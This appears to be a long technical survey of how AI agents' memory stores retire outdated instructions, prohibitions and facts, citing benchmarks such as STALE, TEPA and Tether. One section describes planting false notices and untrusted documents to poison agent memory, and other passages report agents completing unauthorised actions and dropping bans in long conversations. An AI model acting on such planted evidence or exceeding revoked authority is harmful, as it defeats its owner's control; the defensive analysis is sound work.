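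An agent can drop "use print" without overruling the person who wrote it if every module now uses logging. That person probably didn't care about `print` itself. The team wanted new code to look like the old code, and using `print` was the way to do that at the time. Using logging now serves the same wish. The agent has retired a description of how to match the existing code, while the instruction to match it is still in force. Evidence is enough to retire a description like this, but it isn't enough to retire a rule.

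The sentence in the experiment also leaves authority with the user, not the code. The user said in advance which evidence should settle a certain kind of dispute. The owner named no such evidence when he banned the EU server, so the technician's report retires the fact that the backup is broken but not the ban.

Sorting lines this way can go wrong because the same words can express either kind. Suppose a team decides to switch from logging to `print` and writes "use print" in the instruction file before converting the old modules. The agent sees what it saw in the experiment, a file that specifies `print` and code that uses logging, but now the file is right. With Xu and Wu's sentence in place, the agent would keep writing code in the style the team is trying to get rid of. The experiment couldn't measure this error because the file was outdated in all 40 projects, so the 91.4% is a success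 rate only for cases where the agent should follow the code. The second half of Xu and Wu's sentence limits the damage, since the agent reports the conflict and someone can correct it.

One of the 16 kinds of convention concerned how a program stores amounts of money, where the wrong choice can cause rounding errors. Claude Code followed the stale file in fewer than half of its choices about this convention. It may have been judging which convention was better engineering instead of which source was current. An agent that does this will sometimes override a rule that someone set on purpose.

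### False notices that a rule has ended

If an agent can retire a record based on outside evidence, people can try to supply false evidence. The agent might read on a web page or in a forwarded message, perhaps many times, that the ban on the EU server is over when nobody with authority has lifted it.

Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, studied a defence that caps how far a source can change a belief. His memory stores a probability for each possible value of a fact and updates it with every report, according to the report's reliability r:

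```
r  =  min(provenance, content)
```

Provenance is the trust level of the channel, and content is scored by how confident the wording sounds. The content score can only lower a report's weight, because an attacker controls the wording. Singh's scoring program gave falsehoods an average reliability of 0.96 when they were phrased authoritatively and 0.25 when they were hedged.

With only two possible values, such as "the owner lifted the ban" and "he didn't", each report that he did multiplies the odds as follows:

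```
new odds  =  old odds × r / (1 − r)
```

A report with reliability r multiplies the odds of what it claims by r/(1 − r). At r = 0.5 the factor is 1, so the report changes nothing. At 0.6 it is 1.5. If four reports with a reliability of 0.9 have established that the ban stands, the odds in its favor are 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1, and 22 false notices at 0.6 are enough to overturn them. At 0.2 the factor is 1/4, so no number of notices can overturn them.

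Singh's simulations fit this arithmetic. With four trusted reports against up to 50 false ones from a channel rated 0.2, the capped memory never switched to the false claim. A single false report switched a memory that accepted the latest report, and ten switched a memory that followed the majority. The capped memory resisted false reports from channels rated up to 0.5 but failed above about 0.55.

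The cap also blocks accurate corrections. When Singh sent them through a channel rated 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to an average of 54%, and to 21% where there was a lot of conflicting noise. In the two-value case, a report rated below 0.5 counts as evidence against what it asserts, as though the source were usually lying. Setting r to 0.5 for such sources would resist a flood of reports equally well and avoid this reversal, but it still wouldn't let a correction through.

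The defence fails entirely if a false report passes through a trusted source on its way to the memory, because the report takes on that source's higher rating. In Singh's test, these attacks succeeded every time. Rating the report by its original source brought their success rate back to zero, but Singh only simulated the tracking of original sources, and he assigned the trust levels by hand. An agent's own notes create the same problem, because its summary of a web page looks like something the agent knows.

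*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested labels that mark each record's trust level on six current models. Each model acted as an office assistant for 60 simulated sessions and read outside documents, some of which contained false details or instructions. Without labels, this material later caused a wrong action in 2% of cases for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 93% for Llama 4 Maverick. Showing the labels to the model reduced the rate to at most 1% for four models, but left it at 15% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 67% for Llama. When the surrounding software enforced the labels, false material caused wrong actions only with Llama, in about 5% of cases, and only because the simulated user approved it.

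In all 990 cases where a model had both a trusted and an untrusted record on the same matter and used one of them, it used the trusted one. This result is encouraging for bans, and it held even for Llama. A false notice is therefore most dangerous when the owner's actual words are missing.

Instructions can be lost when software merges records. In Motwani's version without enforcement, the software regularly merged records on the same topic and gave the merged record the lowest trust level and earliest expiry date of its parts. A user's own statement could therefore become untrusted and expire after 20 sessions. Keeping trusted and untrusted records apart prevented this. Without that separation, an untrusted document about the EU server could cause the owner's ban on the release agent to lapse, even though no one had claimed it was over.

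Even when nobody was attacking, the enforced version required the agent to have one exchange with the user before acting on each genuine fact from outside. This affected 14% of requests. Motwani's simulated user always knew the right answer immediately, but a busy owner may approve a bad request without reading it.

### Should permissions end more easily than prohibitions?

Wrongly dropping a prohibition usually does more harm than wrongly dropping a permission. One option is therefore that, by default, an agent may drop a permission on fairly weak grounds but may drop a prohibition only if whoever issued it says so.

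Some systems already treat permissions like this. *Mandato* (2026) describes software that checks an agent's actions against digitally signed permissions. It refuses an action if the permission has expired, if it can't verify the signature, or if its list of revoked permissions is too old, so losing contact with the issuer is enough to stop the agent. No language model takes part in the decision. Ding and colleagues describe a related design in which the user's stated intent can reduce what an agent's credentials allow but never extend it.

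Models also respond to being told that a permission has ended, though not equally well. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) reports 36 runs per model in which the authority for a task changed while the agent was working. An agent using a GPT model completed the unauthorised action 25 times when nobody announced the change, but only once when it received an explicit notice. The count fell from 30 to 0 for Sonnet, but only from 26 to 15 for Qwen.

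In long conversations, models tend to make the dangerous error of dropping prohibitions that still apply. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports 4,416 trials on 12 models. As the conversation went on, the models increasingly did things they had been told not to do, but kept doing what they had been told to do. Mistral Large 3's compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while its compliance with positive requirements stayed at 100%. A rule that only the issuer can lift a ban is of little use if the model stops following the ban, so software outside the model has to enforce the ban or keep repeating it.

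The argument against the asymmetric default is that outdated prohibitions pile up. The 73.8% of configuration files that nobody ever changed suggest that most issuers never lift them. Obeying an outdated rule isn't always the cautious choice, either. Codex CLI broke working programs to comply with one. Even when the issuer withdraws an instruction, an agent may keep following it. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) found that a small model with 8 billion parameters kept returning to requirements the user had withdrawn, and did so more often when it had been given more requirements. A one-sentence note recording the withdrawal helped. The tests covered one kind of programming task and at most eight turns.

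Making permissions easy to end also makes it easier to stop an agent's work with false warnings. Limiting who may revoke a permission reduces this risk, and *Mandato* accepts a revocation only from the issuer or a supervisor. A colleague's warning could still be enough for the agent to pause and ask.

The same limit can be recorded as a permission or as a prohibition. "You may spend up to €200 without asking" and "don't spend more than €200 without asking" mean nearly the same thing. But if the permission ends, the agent has to ask about every purchase, and if the prohibition ends, it can spend as much as it likes. It is therefore safer to decide who may end a record by what the change would allow than by how the record is worded. A change that lets the agent do more should need the issuer's approval, while one that makes it do less can rest on weaker grounds. The same rule applies to instructions.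 Dropping "run the tests before you commit" lets the agent commit untested code, so it should need the issuer's approval, whereas a colleague's report of a problem could be enough to hold back Friday's release until the owner replies.

On balance, the asymmetric default is right for bans that prevent serious or irreversible harm, provided the agent reports any evidence that the reason for the ban no longer holds. For minor conventions, it causes more trouble than it prevents. Issuers can avoid much of the trouble by saying at the start what would end a ban and whose report the agent should accept. On day 3, the owner could have written "stay off the EU server until the technician confirms that the backup works". The technician's message on day 20 would then have ended the ban with the owner's authority.

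## Noticing that a later event has outdated a record

On day 22, a public security advisory withdrew a library that version 4 of the release agent's program uses. The agent's store still holds a note from day 12 that version 4 passed its security check. The advisory doesn't mention version 4, and nobody tells the agent that the old result no longer counts. The agent has to notice that the advisory affects the note before deciding whether to retire it.

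A conflict is explicit when a new record gives a different value for the same item, as when the technician's report that the backup works contradicts the note that it is broken. A conflict is implicit when a later event undermines an old record without contradicting it in words. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who says he enjoys cycling to work every day and months later mentions that he broke his leg playing basketball. He never says that he has stopped cycling, but an assistant shouldn't plan next week's commute by bike.

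Some implicit conflicts involve a single attribute. If a user who lives in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland, he implies that his city has changed, and Portland replaces Seattle in the record. The broken leg is a harder case because it changes one attribute, the user's health, which in turn affects another, his commute. Chao and colleagues call this a propagated conflict. The advisory and the security check are another example.

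### Matching records by key

The simplest way to notice an explicit conflict is to file every record under a key that identifies its subject. Two records conflict if they have the same key and incompatible values. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory that works this way. Each record has a key, a value, and counts of the observations that supported it (s) and contradicted it (f). The agent can retrieve only records marked as active. A record that loses this status goes into an archive, which is a form of soft revocation.

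The two counts give a score:

```
q  =  (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)
```

This is a standard estimate (the mean of a Beta-Bernoulli model) of how likely the record is to hold next time. With no observations it is 1/2, and it moves towards the observed success rate as evidence accumulates. A record leaves the active set under either of two conditions:

- q is below 0.3, after at least five observations.
- The recent success rate is below 0.34, after at least three outcomes.

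A new value needs three supporting observations and a score of at least 0.6 to become active.

Suppose the release agent has a record that a certain upload tool works for the test server, and the tool has worked eight times. Then someone reconfigures the server and the tool starts to fail. If "recent" means the last three outcomes, the record changes as follows:

| | s | f | q | Recent successes |
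|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 8 | 0 | 9/10 = 0.90 | 3 of 3 |
| After one failure | 8 | 1 | 9/11 = 0.82 | 2 of 3 |
| After two failures | 8 | 2 | 9/12 = 0.75 | 1 of 3 |

One in three is just below 0.34, so the agent retires the record after the second failure, when q is still 0.75. Using q alone, the agent would have needed 21 failures to retire it, because q counts each of the eight old successes as much as each new failure. Consistent with this, Zhou and colleagues found that moderate changes to the threshold for q made almost no difference, while a longer window for recent outcomes slowed the agent's adaptation.

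Once another tool has worked three times, its score is 4/5 and the agent can adopt it. Because the window is short, the agent would also retire a good record after two failures during a brief outage. The method also works only for records that the agent can test by acting on them; failed uploads, however many, can't show that the owner has lifted a ban.

### How memory can be worse than none

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on streams of 160 tasks in which the correct tool changed without notice. For 40 of those tasks, a phase called full reversal, the tool that had worked before was the wrong one. They ran one version as a simulation and another with real files. A third test used changing user preferences and a variant of TEPA that tries out a new record before adopting it. The table gives success rates during full reversal.

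| Memory | Simulated tools | Real files | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only adds records | 0.210 | 0.203 | 0.138 |
| Last write wins | 0.210 | 0.203 | – |
| None | 0.309 | 0.298 | 0.837 |
| TEPA | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.872 |

The first column contains the figures Bronsdon cited to show that outdated records can be worse than none. An agent without a memory sometimes picks the right tool by chance, while an agent with a stale record keeps picking the wrong one. Zhou and colleagues express the condition for harm as

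```
ξ · η  >  b
```

where ξ is the probability that a stale record reaches the agent, η is the probability that the agent then follows it, and b is the benefit of the records that are still current. If a stale record turns up in 60% of tasks and the agent follows it in 80% of those, it costs at least 48 percentage points compared with a memory that had retired it. The rest of the memory would have to contribute more than that to be worth having.

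Last-write-wins memory, which keeps only the newest value for each key, did badly because in this test it stored a new value only after a success, and an agent that kept choosing the old tool was unlikely to succeed.

These results show what retiring records can achieve under favourable conditions. The researchers supplied the keys. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted 10% of the keys in the simulated test, TEPA's success rate fell to 0.886, and with 20% corrupted, to 0.777. The agents in all three tests were also deterministic programs. A language model might well try another tool after one had failed five times, whatever its notes recommended.

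The counts are also unnecessary when someone plainly states the new fact. On a short set of such updates from MemoryAgentBench, a public test of agent memory, TEPA and last-write-wins both scored 0.890, while a memory that only added records scored 0.583. *StateFuse* (2026) reports a similar tie on questions from the same benchmark, where last-write-wins and a memory that keeps conflicting values side by side both scored 97.5%, although last-write-wins never showed that there had been a contradiction. If the owner writes that release day is now Thursday, the agent can replace the old value at once, provided it keeps the old value on file.

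Key matching did not help when a question required combining two facts. TEPA got 4% of those questions right, compared with 28% for GPT-4o with the whole text in its context window. *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (2026) repeats the GPT-4o score from the benchmark's first paper.

### When nobody supplies the key

To use keys on ordinary messages, an agent has to recognise that two sentences are about the same thing. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how much this matters, using 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rides for. The memory received the facts in order, then had to return the current one. The table gives the share of test questions for which the top result was current, first when every statement used the full name and then when later statements used a short form, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard.

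| How the memory matches statements | Full names | Short forms |
|---|---|---|
| Exact name | 97.2% | 16.9% |
| Similar meaning, by a numerical comparison of the texts | 85.9% | 51.3% |
| Similar spelling, using a list of known names | 96.8% | 71.4% |
| Same, applied to the question as well | 98.9% | 83.1% |
| Perfect knowledge of which facts match | 97.9% | 82.7% |

The memory in the last row still searched by similarity when it answered, so its result is not an upper limit. Ordinary name matching recovers most of the loss, but Murshed created the short forms mechanically by cutting down the full names. Name matching would not link a message about snapshots in Frankfurt to a record about the EU server's backup, because the two share no name.

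If the agent fails to match a new record to the one it replaces, both stay active. Murshed compared two memories that always listed the same record first, but one also kept older versions further down the list. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 98.3% of questions correctly without the older versions and 32.7% with them. Showing the year of each statement eliminated the difference.

Matching records too loosely causes the opposite error, replacing facts that are still true. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) describes a memory that replaces an old fact when a new one has the same subject and relation. Without replacement, its accuracy on changing facts fell from 0.99 to 0.33. But an early version that merged too many facts scored 0.62 on one set of unchanging facts, compared with 0.82 for the corrected version.

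Letting a language model decide which records are outdated can also destroy good ones. Murshed rebuilt ERASE, a published method in which a model rereads the five stored facts nearest to each new statement and keeps, rewrites or deletes them. With the small Qwen model, ERASE deleted facts about people and organisations that the new statement didn't mention. For 13.3% of the facts tested, no version appeared in the search results afterwards. With a larger model, GLM-4.6, ERASE did much better, returning the current fact first in 95.3% of cases with full names but only 71.3% with short forms.

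### When the agent rewrites its own notes

Many agents have no keys. They reread their notes after each session and write a new version, so they have to spot a changed fact while deciding what to keep. Patel (2026) tested this in *Supersede* with 78 questions about facts that changed during a conversation. In one condition, the model had the whole conversation in its context window. In the other, it read one session at a time, rewrote notes limited to 300 characters, and answered from the notes alone.

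GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 92% with the full conversation to 77% with its own notes, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini's fell from 82% to 63%. In a further test on 25 questions, lengthening the conversations from about two sessions to 48 lowered GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy from 68% to 28%. Raising the limit on its notes to about 7,150 characters didn't help.

Patel concludes that models understand updates but maintain their notes poorly. The poor maintenance is clear, but not every error is a failure to retire an old value. When asked where Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 replied that it had no information about her, so it had lost the subject entirely. Because every question concerned a changed fact, the test can't distinguish trouble with changes from the ordinary loss of detail in a very short summary.

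Patel then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for answering with the current value in 2,000 artificial conversations. On the real questions, it went from 7 correct answers (9.0%) to 13 (16.7%). This suggests that the skill can be trained, but the result comes from one training run, and nobody has shown that such training would close the 15-point gap in GPT-5.4.

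### Conflicts that nobody states

Chao and colleagues wrote 400 scenarios with implicit conflicts, half of them propagated. They hid the two relevant conversations for each scenario in histories of up to 150,000 tokens (words or parts of words), then asked three questions about it. For the cyclist, the first question is directly whether he still commutes by bike. The second is a request for a maintenance plan on the grounds that he rides every day, which assumes the old state still holds. The third is a request for a commute plan that mentions neither the bike nor the leg.

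In the table, the first figure in each pair is for conflicts about one attribute and the second is for propagated conflicts.

| System | Recognises the change | Rejects the false premise | Acts on the change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
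| LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMem | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the models tested without an added memory. It usually recognised a change when asked about it but still went along with most requests that assumed the old state. This is worrying for agents at work, because people usually make requests that depend on a record without asking whether it still holds.

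LightMem, an add-on memory system, often retrieved the old record but failed to detect that new evidence conflicted with it. In 60.5% of cases, the old record was among the three that LightMem retrieved when new evidence arrived, but it identified only 3.3% of those old records as needing an update.

CUPMem, the prototype that Chao and colleagues built in response, makes this judgment whenever a new session arrives. It files records by area of life and searches both the area a change directly concerns and any others it might affect. For example, a move to another city prompts it to search the records about commuting. A language model then decides whether to keep each old record, mark it stale, replace it or mark its current value as unknown. When answering, the system uses only active records and blocks any request that assumes a stale one.

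CUPMem raised the overall score on GPT-4o-mini from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from recognising changes and rejecting false premises. It still acted correctly in fewer than half of the cases, perhaps because it ran on an old, small model. In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that CUPMem acted correctly in 75% of a sample of propagated conflicts when it ran on a much larger Qwen model.

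Xiong and colleagues also tested other models on all 200 propagated conflicts. In their baseline, which had no special check, Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.3%, Qwen3.5-122B scored 28.3% and a July 2026 version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 22.1%. These scores are not directly comparable with Gemini 3.1 Pro's earlier average of 46.0% on the same half of the benchmark, because Xiong and colleagues used a different set-up and a different model to grade the answers. Neither group tested the strongest models of late 2026.

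### A change or only a hint

A high score on STALE isn't always a sign of good judgment. In one of Chao and colleagues' examples, a user who has become used to living in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in his boot after dry heat drives it indoors. The benchmark treats this as evidence that he no longer lives in Portland, although he might be on holiday.

Chen and Le (2026), in *Suggested Change Is a Separate Test for Memory-Retirement Gates*, relabelled 179 of the benchmark's conflicts using three categories. If a user once said he drives a blue sedan, "Sold the sedan; I drive a hatchback now" establishes a change, and the agent may retire the record. "Test-drove a hatchback today" only suggests one, so the agent should attach the remark to the record as pending evidence and leave the record active. In the third category, the new remark is compatible with the old record and the agent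 does nothing. Annotators checked whether they had to write "assuming..." to conclude that the record had ended.

Only 72 of the 179 conflicts counted as established changes. Part of the difference arises because Chen and Le require both remarks to concern the same attribute, which excludes propagated conflicts. Even so, a system that retires records on weak hints can score well on the original labels.

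They then measured how often several systems retired a record in each case. Jev is a commercial model that returns a score or picks from a list of options, and Mem0 is a widely used memory system.

| System | Retires after an established change | Retires after a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, yes-or-no decision | 93.1% | 39.2% |
| Jev, three categories | 77.8% | 15.5% |
| Mem0's update step, on a small Qwen model | 33.3% | 8.2% |

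The improvement in the second row came from better instructions and from showing Jev the user's original remark, which is a practical reason to store the original wording with each record. When Chen and Le kept both changes but went back to asking Jev for a yes-or-no answer, it still retired about as few records on a hint. The 15.5% is probably too favourable, because language models supplied most of the labels. On the 25 hints that people labelled, the same version of Jev retired 48% of the records.

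Pending evidence suits the release agent's store well because the technician only mentioned that someone had repaired the backup. The remark is a good reason to test the backup or ask about it.

### Proposing conflicts, then verifying them

An agent with hundreds of records can't carefully compare each new event with all of them. Xiong and colleagues built TRACE for an agent that rejoins a team after an absence and has to find out which of its records still apply. TRACE first removes records that have expired or that someone has expressly revoked or replaced. A language model then scans the remaining records and later events, and lists every pair in which the event might undermine the record. Finally, a model rereads the original text of each pair and decides whether the conflict is real.

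Xiong and colleagues illustrate this with a family's travel plan. An agent's notes list a booking at the Sunrise Hotel, a pickup from the hotel at 8:00 and a train at 9:00. While the agent is away, its teammates move the booking to the Riverside Hotel and the train to 9:30. The new booking and timetable explicitly replace the old ones, but nobody cancels the old pickup, and the team still has to confirm a new pickup place and time. The scan pairs the pickup with the change of hotel, and the verifier confirms that the car would go to the wrong place. The later train alone wouldn't have made the pickup outdated, since an early pickup still gets the family to the station.

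On the 200 propagated conflicts from STALE, with the Qwen model, the scan proposed 5,610 pairs and the verifier accepted 385. TRACE scored 52.3% with this search for implicit conflicts and 26.5% without it. The search brought no consistent gain on Memora, a test in which users state changes openly, so the extra work is worthwhile mainly for implicit conflicts.

If the scan misses a pair, the verifier never checks it and the stale record stays in use. If the scan proposes too many pairs, the verifier uses more compute and has more chances to retire a good record. The verifier can also reject a real conflict. The figure of 385 doesn't show how often any of these errors occurred. Each history contained one planted conflict, so the accepted pairs include either several records affected by the same event or records unrelated to the planted conflict.

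In one failed case, a user who had preferred familiar places later described exploring new neighbourhoods without a plan. TRACE did not confirm a conflict and kept recommending repeat visits. In another, a user switched from his own devices to borrowed tablets, and TRACE correctly retired the record that he relied on his own. But when he asked about a software licence tied to a single machine, the agent declined to advise him, saying it lacked details about his software and finances.

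On the 60 cases where Xiong and colleagues compared them, CUPMem was 80.6% accurate and TRACE was 58.9% accurate, but CUPMem used about two million tokens per case, four times as many as TRACE. That is a lot of tokens to use on finding connections that someone may already have known. If the release agent had recorded on day 12 which libraries its security check covered, it could have gone straight from the advisory to the outdated result.

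## Carrying a withdrawal through to everything that rested on it

The day 22 advisory names a library, while the day 12 note names only version 4. When the advisory arrives, a search of the memory store for that library may return nothing about version 4. When the owner says "deploy to every server" on day 26, a search for version 4 will find the note that it passed its security check, but probably not the advisory. Every record in the store was accurate when it was written, but an agent that trusts the note will still install software containing a withdrawn library.

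*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the non-locality of invalidation. People announce a failure at its source, such as a library or a signing key, but the damage occurs in things built on it. The paper's system, Tether, stores a link, or dependency edge, from each verdict to what it depends on. This link does much the same job as a justification in truth maintenance.

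### Why a better reader is not enough

Tether deals with objects that have numbered versions, such as libraries, datasets and keys. One version can rest on exact versions of other objects, called its parents. The rule for passing is:

```
pass(v)  =  own(v)  ∧  pass(u) for every parent u of v
```

Here own(v) is true as long as nothing is wrong with v itself. The distance d is the number of edges between v and the nearest object for which own is false. Version 4 is at distance 1 from the withdrawn library, and an installer that contains version 4 would be at distance 2.

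Suppose two memory stores are identical except that only one contains a record of the library's failure. When the agent decides whether to deploy version 4, it retrieves the same ten records from either store, none of them about the library. Its input is the same in both cases, so it will make the same decision (or, if it chooses at random, make each decision with the same probability). Whether it deploys or holds back, it will be wrong for one of the stores. It can be right for both only by running the security check again, which is the work the note was supposed to save.

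Wang and colleagues call this the locality observation. A more capable language model can't solve the problem, because the missing information isn't in its input. Retrieving more records helps only until the store grows or the chain of dependencies gets longer. Some other part of the system has to search the rest of the store and either change how the old verdict appears to the agent or add the missing records.

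### How Tether works

When an agent reaches a verdict, the things it rests on are usually in view, for example in a list of libraries that a user has just pasted. By the time one of them fails, that list is long gone from the context window. Tether therefore writes the edges early and uses them late:

1. After each session, a language model reads the transcript and a few retrieved records, then writes new records of one fact each. The record of a check gives an exact version and a verdict of passed, failed or not established. Tether adds a field that lists the versions the verdict rests on.
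2. When news of a failure arrives, the model records it for the object that failed. It doesn't have to find out what depends on that object.
3. Before the agent reads its memory for a new request, ordinary code searches the whole store for versions that have failed, have no established verdict, or have a newer version on record. From these it follows the edges, over any number of steps, to every verdict that rests on them.
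4. The agent sees those verdicts as "not established". The stored records don't change, and the code repeats the search at the next reading.

If the release agent had checked both the library and version 4 on day 12, its records would develop like this:

| | Library | Version 4, as stored | Version 4, as the agent sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 12, after the check | passed | passed | passed |
| Day 22, after the advisory | failed | passed | not established |
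| Day 26, after a new check | failed | failed | failed |

"Not established" corresponds to "out" in Doyle's system. Version 4 may still be safe, since the program may never use the faulty part of the library. The agent has a reason to check again, and the new result replaces the old one.

Wang and colleagues also tried two other ways of using the same edges. In one, the code saved "not established" in the store after each session. Agents then published more failing objects (2.0% of those with a failure upstream, compared with 0.3%), because the model that wrote later records treated these saved values as if someone had stated them. In the other, the agent received the upstream records and had to work out the consequences. The rate rose to 2.6%, and the agent used 55% more tokens. Code can search the edges in less than a tenth of a millisecond, so there is little reason to leave the search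 to a language model.

### Publishing what should have been held back

To test Tether, Wang and colleagues built FALLOUT, a program that generates long simulated work histories in software, research and manufacturing. Users paste in documents that list dependencies and ask the agent to verify objects. At least five sessions later, an object fails. Usually a user passes on a notice that names only the failed object, sometimes while asking for something else. The agent must then publish or hold back several objects. It can call a verification tool that is always right, but each call has a cost, so its instructions tell it to reuse what its memory already establishes.

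The main test covered 60 such worlds and 2,903 decisions, all with the model GPT-6-luna. Every memory system received the same conversations. The middle column gives the share of objects that the agent published despite a failure upstream.

| Memory | Published despite a failure upstream | Checks per object |
|---|---|---|
| None, always verify | 0% | 1.00 |
| Separate facts, no edges | 61.9% | 0.27 |
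| Mem0 | 42.2% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Separate facts, all verdicts cleared after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

Tether needed 37% fewer checks than verifying everything. Clearing every verdict after any failure was just as safe but took 32% more checks than Tether, because the agent had to re-verify nearly everything the failure hadn't touched. Failures in the test also came late and close together, which suited that method. A store that receives a security advisory every few days would be clearing its verdicts constantly.

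With separate facts, the error rate rose with distance, from 55% at one step to 71% at three or more. This fits the locality observation. When nothing about the failure was in view and the agent decided without checking, it published 645 of 657 failing objects. But the observation doesn't explain every error. With a record of the failure in view, the agent still published 199 of 318. When the agent and the model that wrote its memory could both see the entire store, the overall error rate fell only to 25%. A better reader could presumably reduce those errors.

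A-Mem links notes on related topics, and Graphiti stores facts as dated relations between things. Both were fairly safe, mainly because the agent checked so often. Graphiti retires a fact when a newer one contradicts it, but the fact that a key was revoked doesn't contradict the statement that a library passed.

Wang and colleagues also replayed 24 real security advisories for Go libraries, a situation close to the release agent's. When a user forwarded an advisory and asked for a new check, the agent published 62% of the dependent software with separate facts and none with Tether. When the user only mentioned the advisory in passing, both memories usually failed to record which versions it covered, which left Tether without a recorded failure to follow edges from. The agent then published about two thirds of the directly affected versions. Tether still stopped everything further downstream,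 but only because the store happened to contain newer versions of the faulty libraries. Without that trigger, the figure was 54%.

### When the edges are missing

In the main test, users stated the dependencies in the same message that asked for the check, and Tether's writer recorded 99.8% of them. In a variant, the two came in separate sessions:

| When the user stated the dependencies | Edges recorded | Published despite a failure upstream |
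|---|---|---|
| With the request to verify | 100% | 0.6% |
| In an earlier session | 84% | 9.4% |
| In a later session | 66% | 22.1% |

The locality problem had moved from reading to writing. When the dependencies came first, the writer recorded all 274 edges whose descriptions were among its retrieved records and none of the other 52. When they came later, the writer had to reopen a finished verdict to add them, and often left them as separate facts instead. Weaker writers did worse even in the main test. With a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model as both writer and agent, the rate was 30%, compared with 78% using separate facts.

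The release agent could avoid most of this by saving the program's dependency file with the result of the security check. In the replay with real advisories, Tether's writer recovered 332 of 334 edges from such files. If an agent's edges are incomplete and even one bad publication would be unacceptable, Wang and colleagues advise that it keep verifying everything.

*PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from a group that overlaps with Tether's, bypasses the problem by having annotators supply the edges. Each of its 100 cases contains six old records, one new piece of evidence and three questions. Three of the old records form a chain, such as a note that a hotel has rooms, a recommendation based on the note, and a booking decision based on the recommendation. When the hotel sells out, PACMI marks the note as superseded, the recommendation as needing verification and the decision as of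 historical interest only. The other three records stay active, including one that resembles the outdated note but doesn't depend on it.

PACMI answered 99% of the 300 questions correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative. Following edges contributed very little to this, since removing that step raised the errors only from 3 to 11, which could be chance (p = 0.057). There were so few records that the model usually had both the new evidence and the affected notes in its context anyway. Removing a separate check for questions that assumed an outdated fact had a much larger effect, raising the errors on those questions from 3 to 50 out of 100. A method that rewrote old records in place answered only 42% of the questions about the past correctly, which is another argument for soft revocation.

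### Inferring the edges from conversation

People at work rarely say outright that one thing depends on another. Suppose an agent has noted that a user is free on Friday afternoon and concluded that a 3 p.m. review is feasible. If the user then mentions a flight that afternoon, the agent may correct the note but keep the conclusion.

*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces StateGraph to find such links. StateGraph first selects pairs of records that share a task, an action or a connecting word such as "because". A language model then classifies each pair by whether the second record would still hold if the first failed and everything else stayed the same. The link is strict if the second record would no longer hold, weak if it would only lose some support, and absent if the failure would make no difference. When a record fails, StateGraph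 retires the records that strictly depend on it, unless they have other support, and marks weakly dependent ones as uncertain.

The group tested it on StateChangeBench, 50 cases they wrote themselves. In 17 of these, some records look affected but should be kept. The F1 scores below combine the share of retired records that should have been retired with the share of affected records the system found. CUPMem is the group's own version of Chao and colleagues' prototype.

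| Steps from the change | StateGraph | CUPMem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.7 | 75.8 |
| 2 | 79.3 | 62.9 |
| 3 or more | 75.1 | 49.1 |
| All | 79.5 | 64.3 |

StateGraph's advantage grows with distance from the change, as one would expect if searching for related records works less well further away. But there were only 10 to 15 cases at each distance and no significance tests, and the group didn't record how many runs the figures combine. StateGraph also proposed only 62.5% of the true dependencies as candidates, so an agent will probably miss many dependencies in ordinary conversation.

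### Working out the consequences without edges

*MEME* (2026) uses two tasks to test whether agents can update dependent facts without stored edges. In Cascade, a user states a rule, such as which medicine to switch to if a diagnosis changes, and later reports the new diagnosis. The agent must then name the new medicine. In Absence, the earlier fact changes but no rule provides a replacement, so the agent should answer that the current value is uncertain. The agent gets credit only if it also gave the right answer before the change.

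Six memory systems running on GPT-4.1-mini, an old and small model, averaged 3% on Cascade and 2% on Absence over 100 histories. They averaged 62% when they only had to recall a fact word for word. Optimising the prompts for storing and retrieving memories left both scores near zero. Retrieving up to 40 records didn't improve Cascade scores, and Absence scores never rose above 24%. With 20 or 40 records, the systems had retrieved both the rule and the change in 45% of the Cascade failures and 84% of the Absence failures, so a large part of the difficulty was in using them.

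The best combination was Claude Opus 4.7 keeping its notes in one plain text file, which scored 32% on Cascade and 60% on Absence in 20 histories. Opus wrote down what a value depended on next to the value itself. When the earlier fact changed, it looked for these notes and immediately updated the values, so answering later only required finding one sentence. The method cost about 23 times as much as using GPT-4.1-mini with the same file, and verbatim recall fell from 95% to 60%. Opus did nothing comparable when using Mem0 or Graphiti, which break text into short facts and lose the conditional wording.

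Models trace the effects of a withdrawal much more accurately when they are told what each conclusion depends on. *RECON* (Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi, 2026) tested models on long criminal, medical and financial case files in which someone later withdraws a piece of evidence. The models had to determine which conclusions no longer held and which ones other evidence still supported. The best system working from the case file answered 18.2% of the questions correctly, while a model given the true dependency graph answered 81.8%. Part of the gap comes from format, since the graph also replaced up to 100,000 tokens of narrative with structured data.

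### Noticing a change and repairing the record

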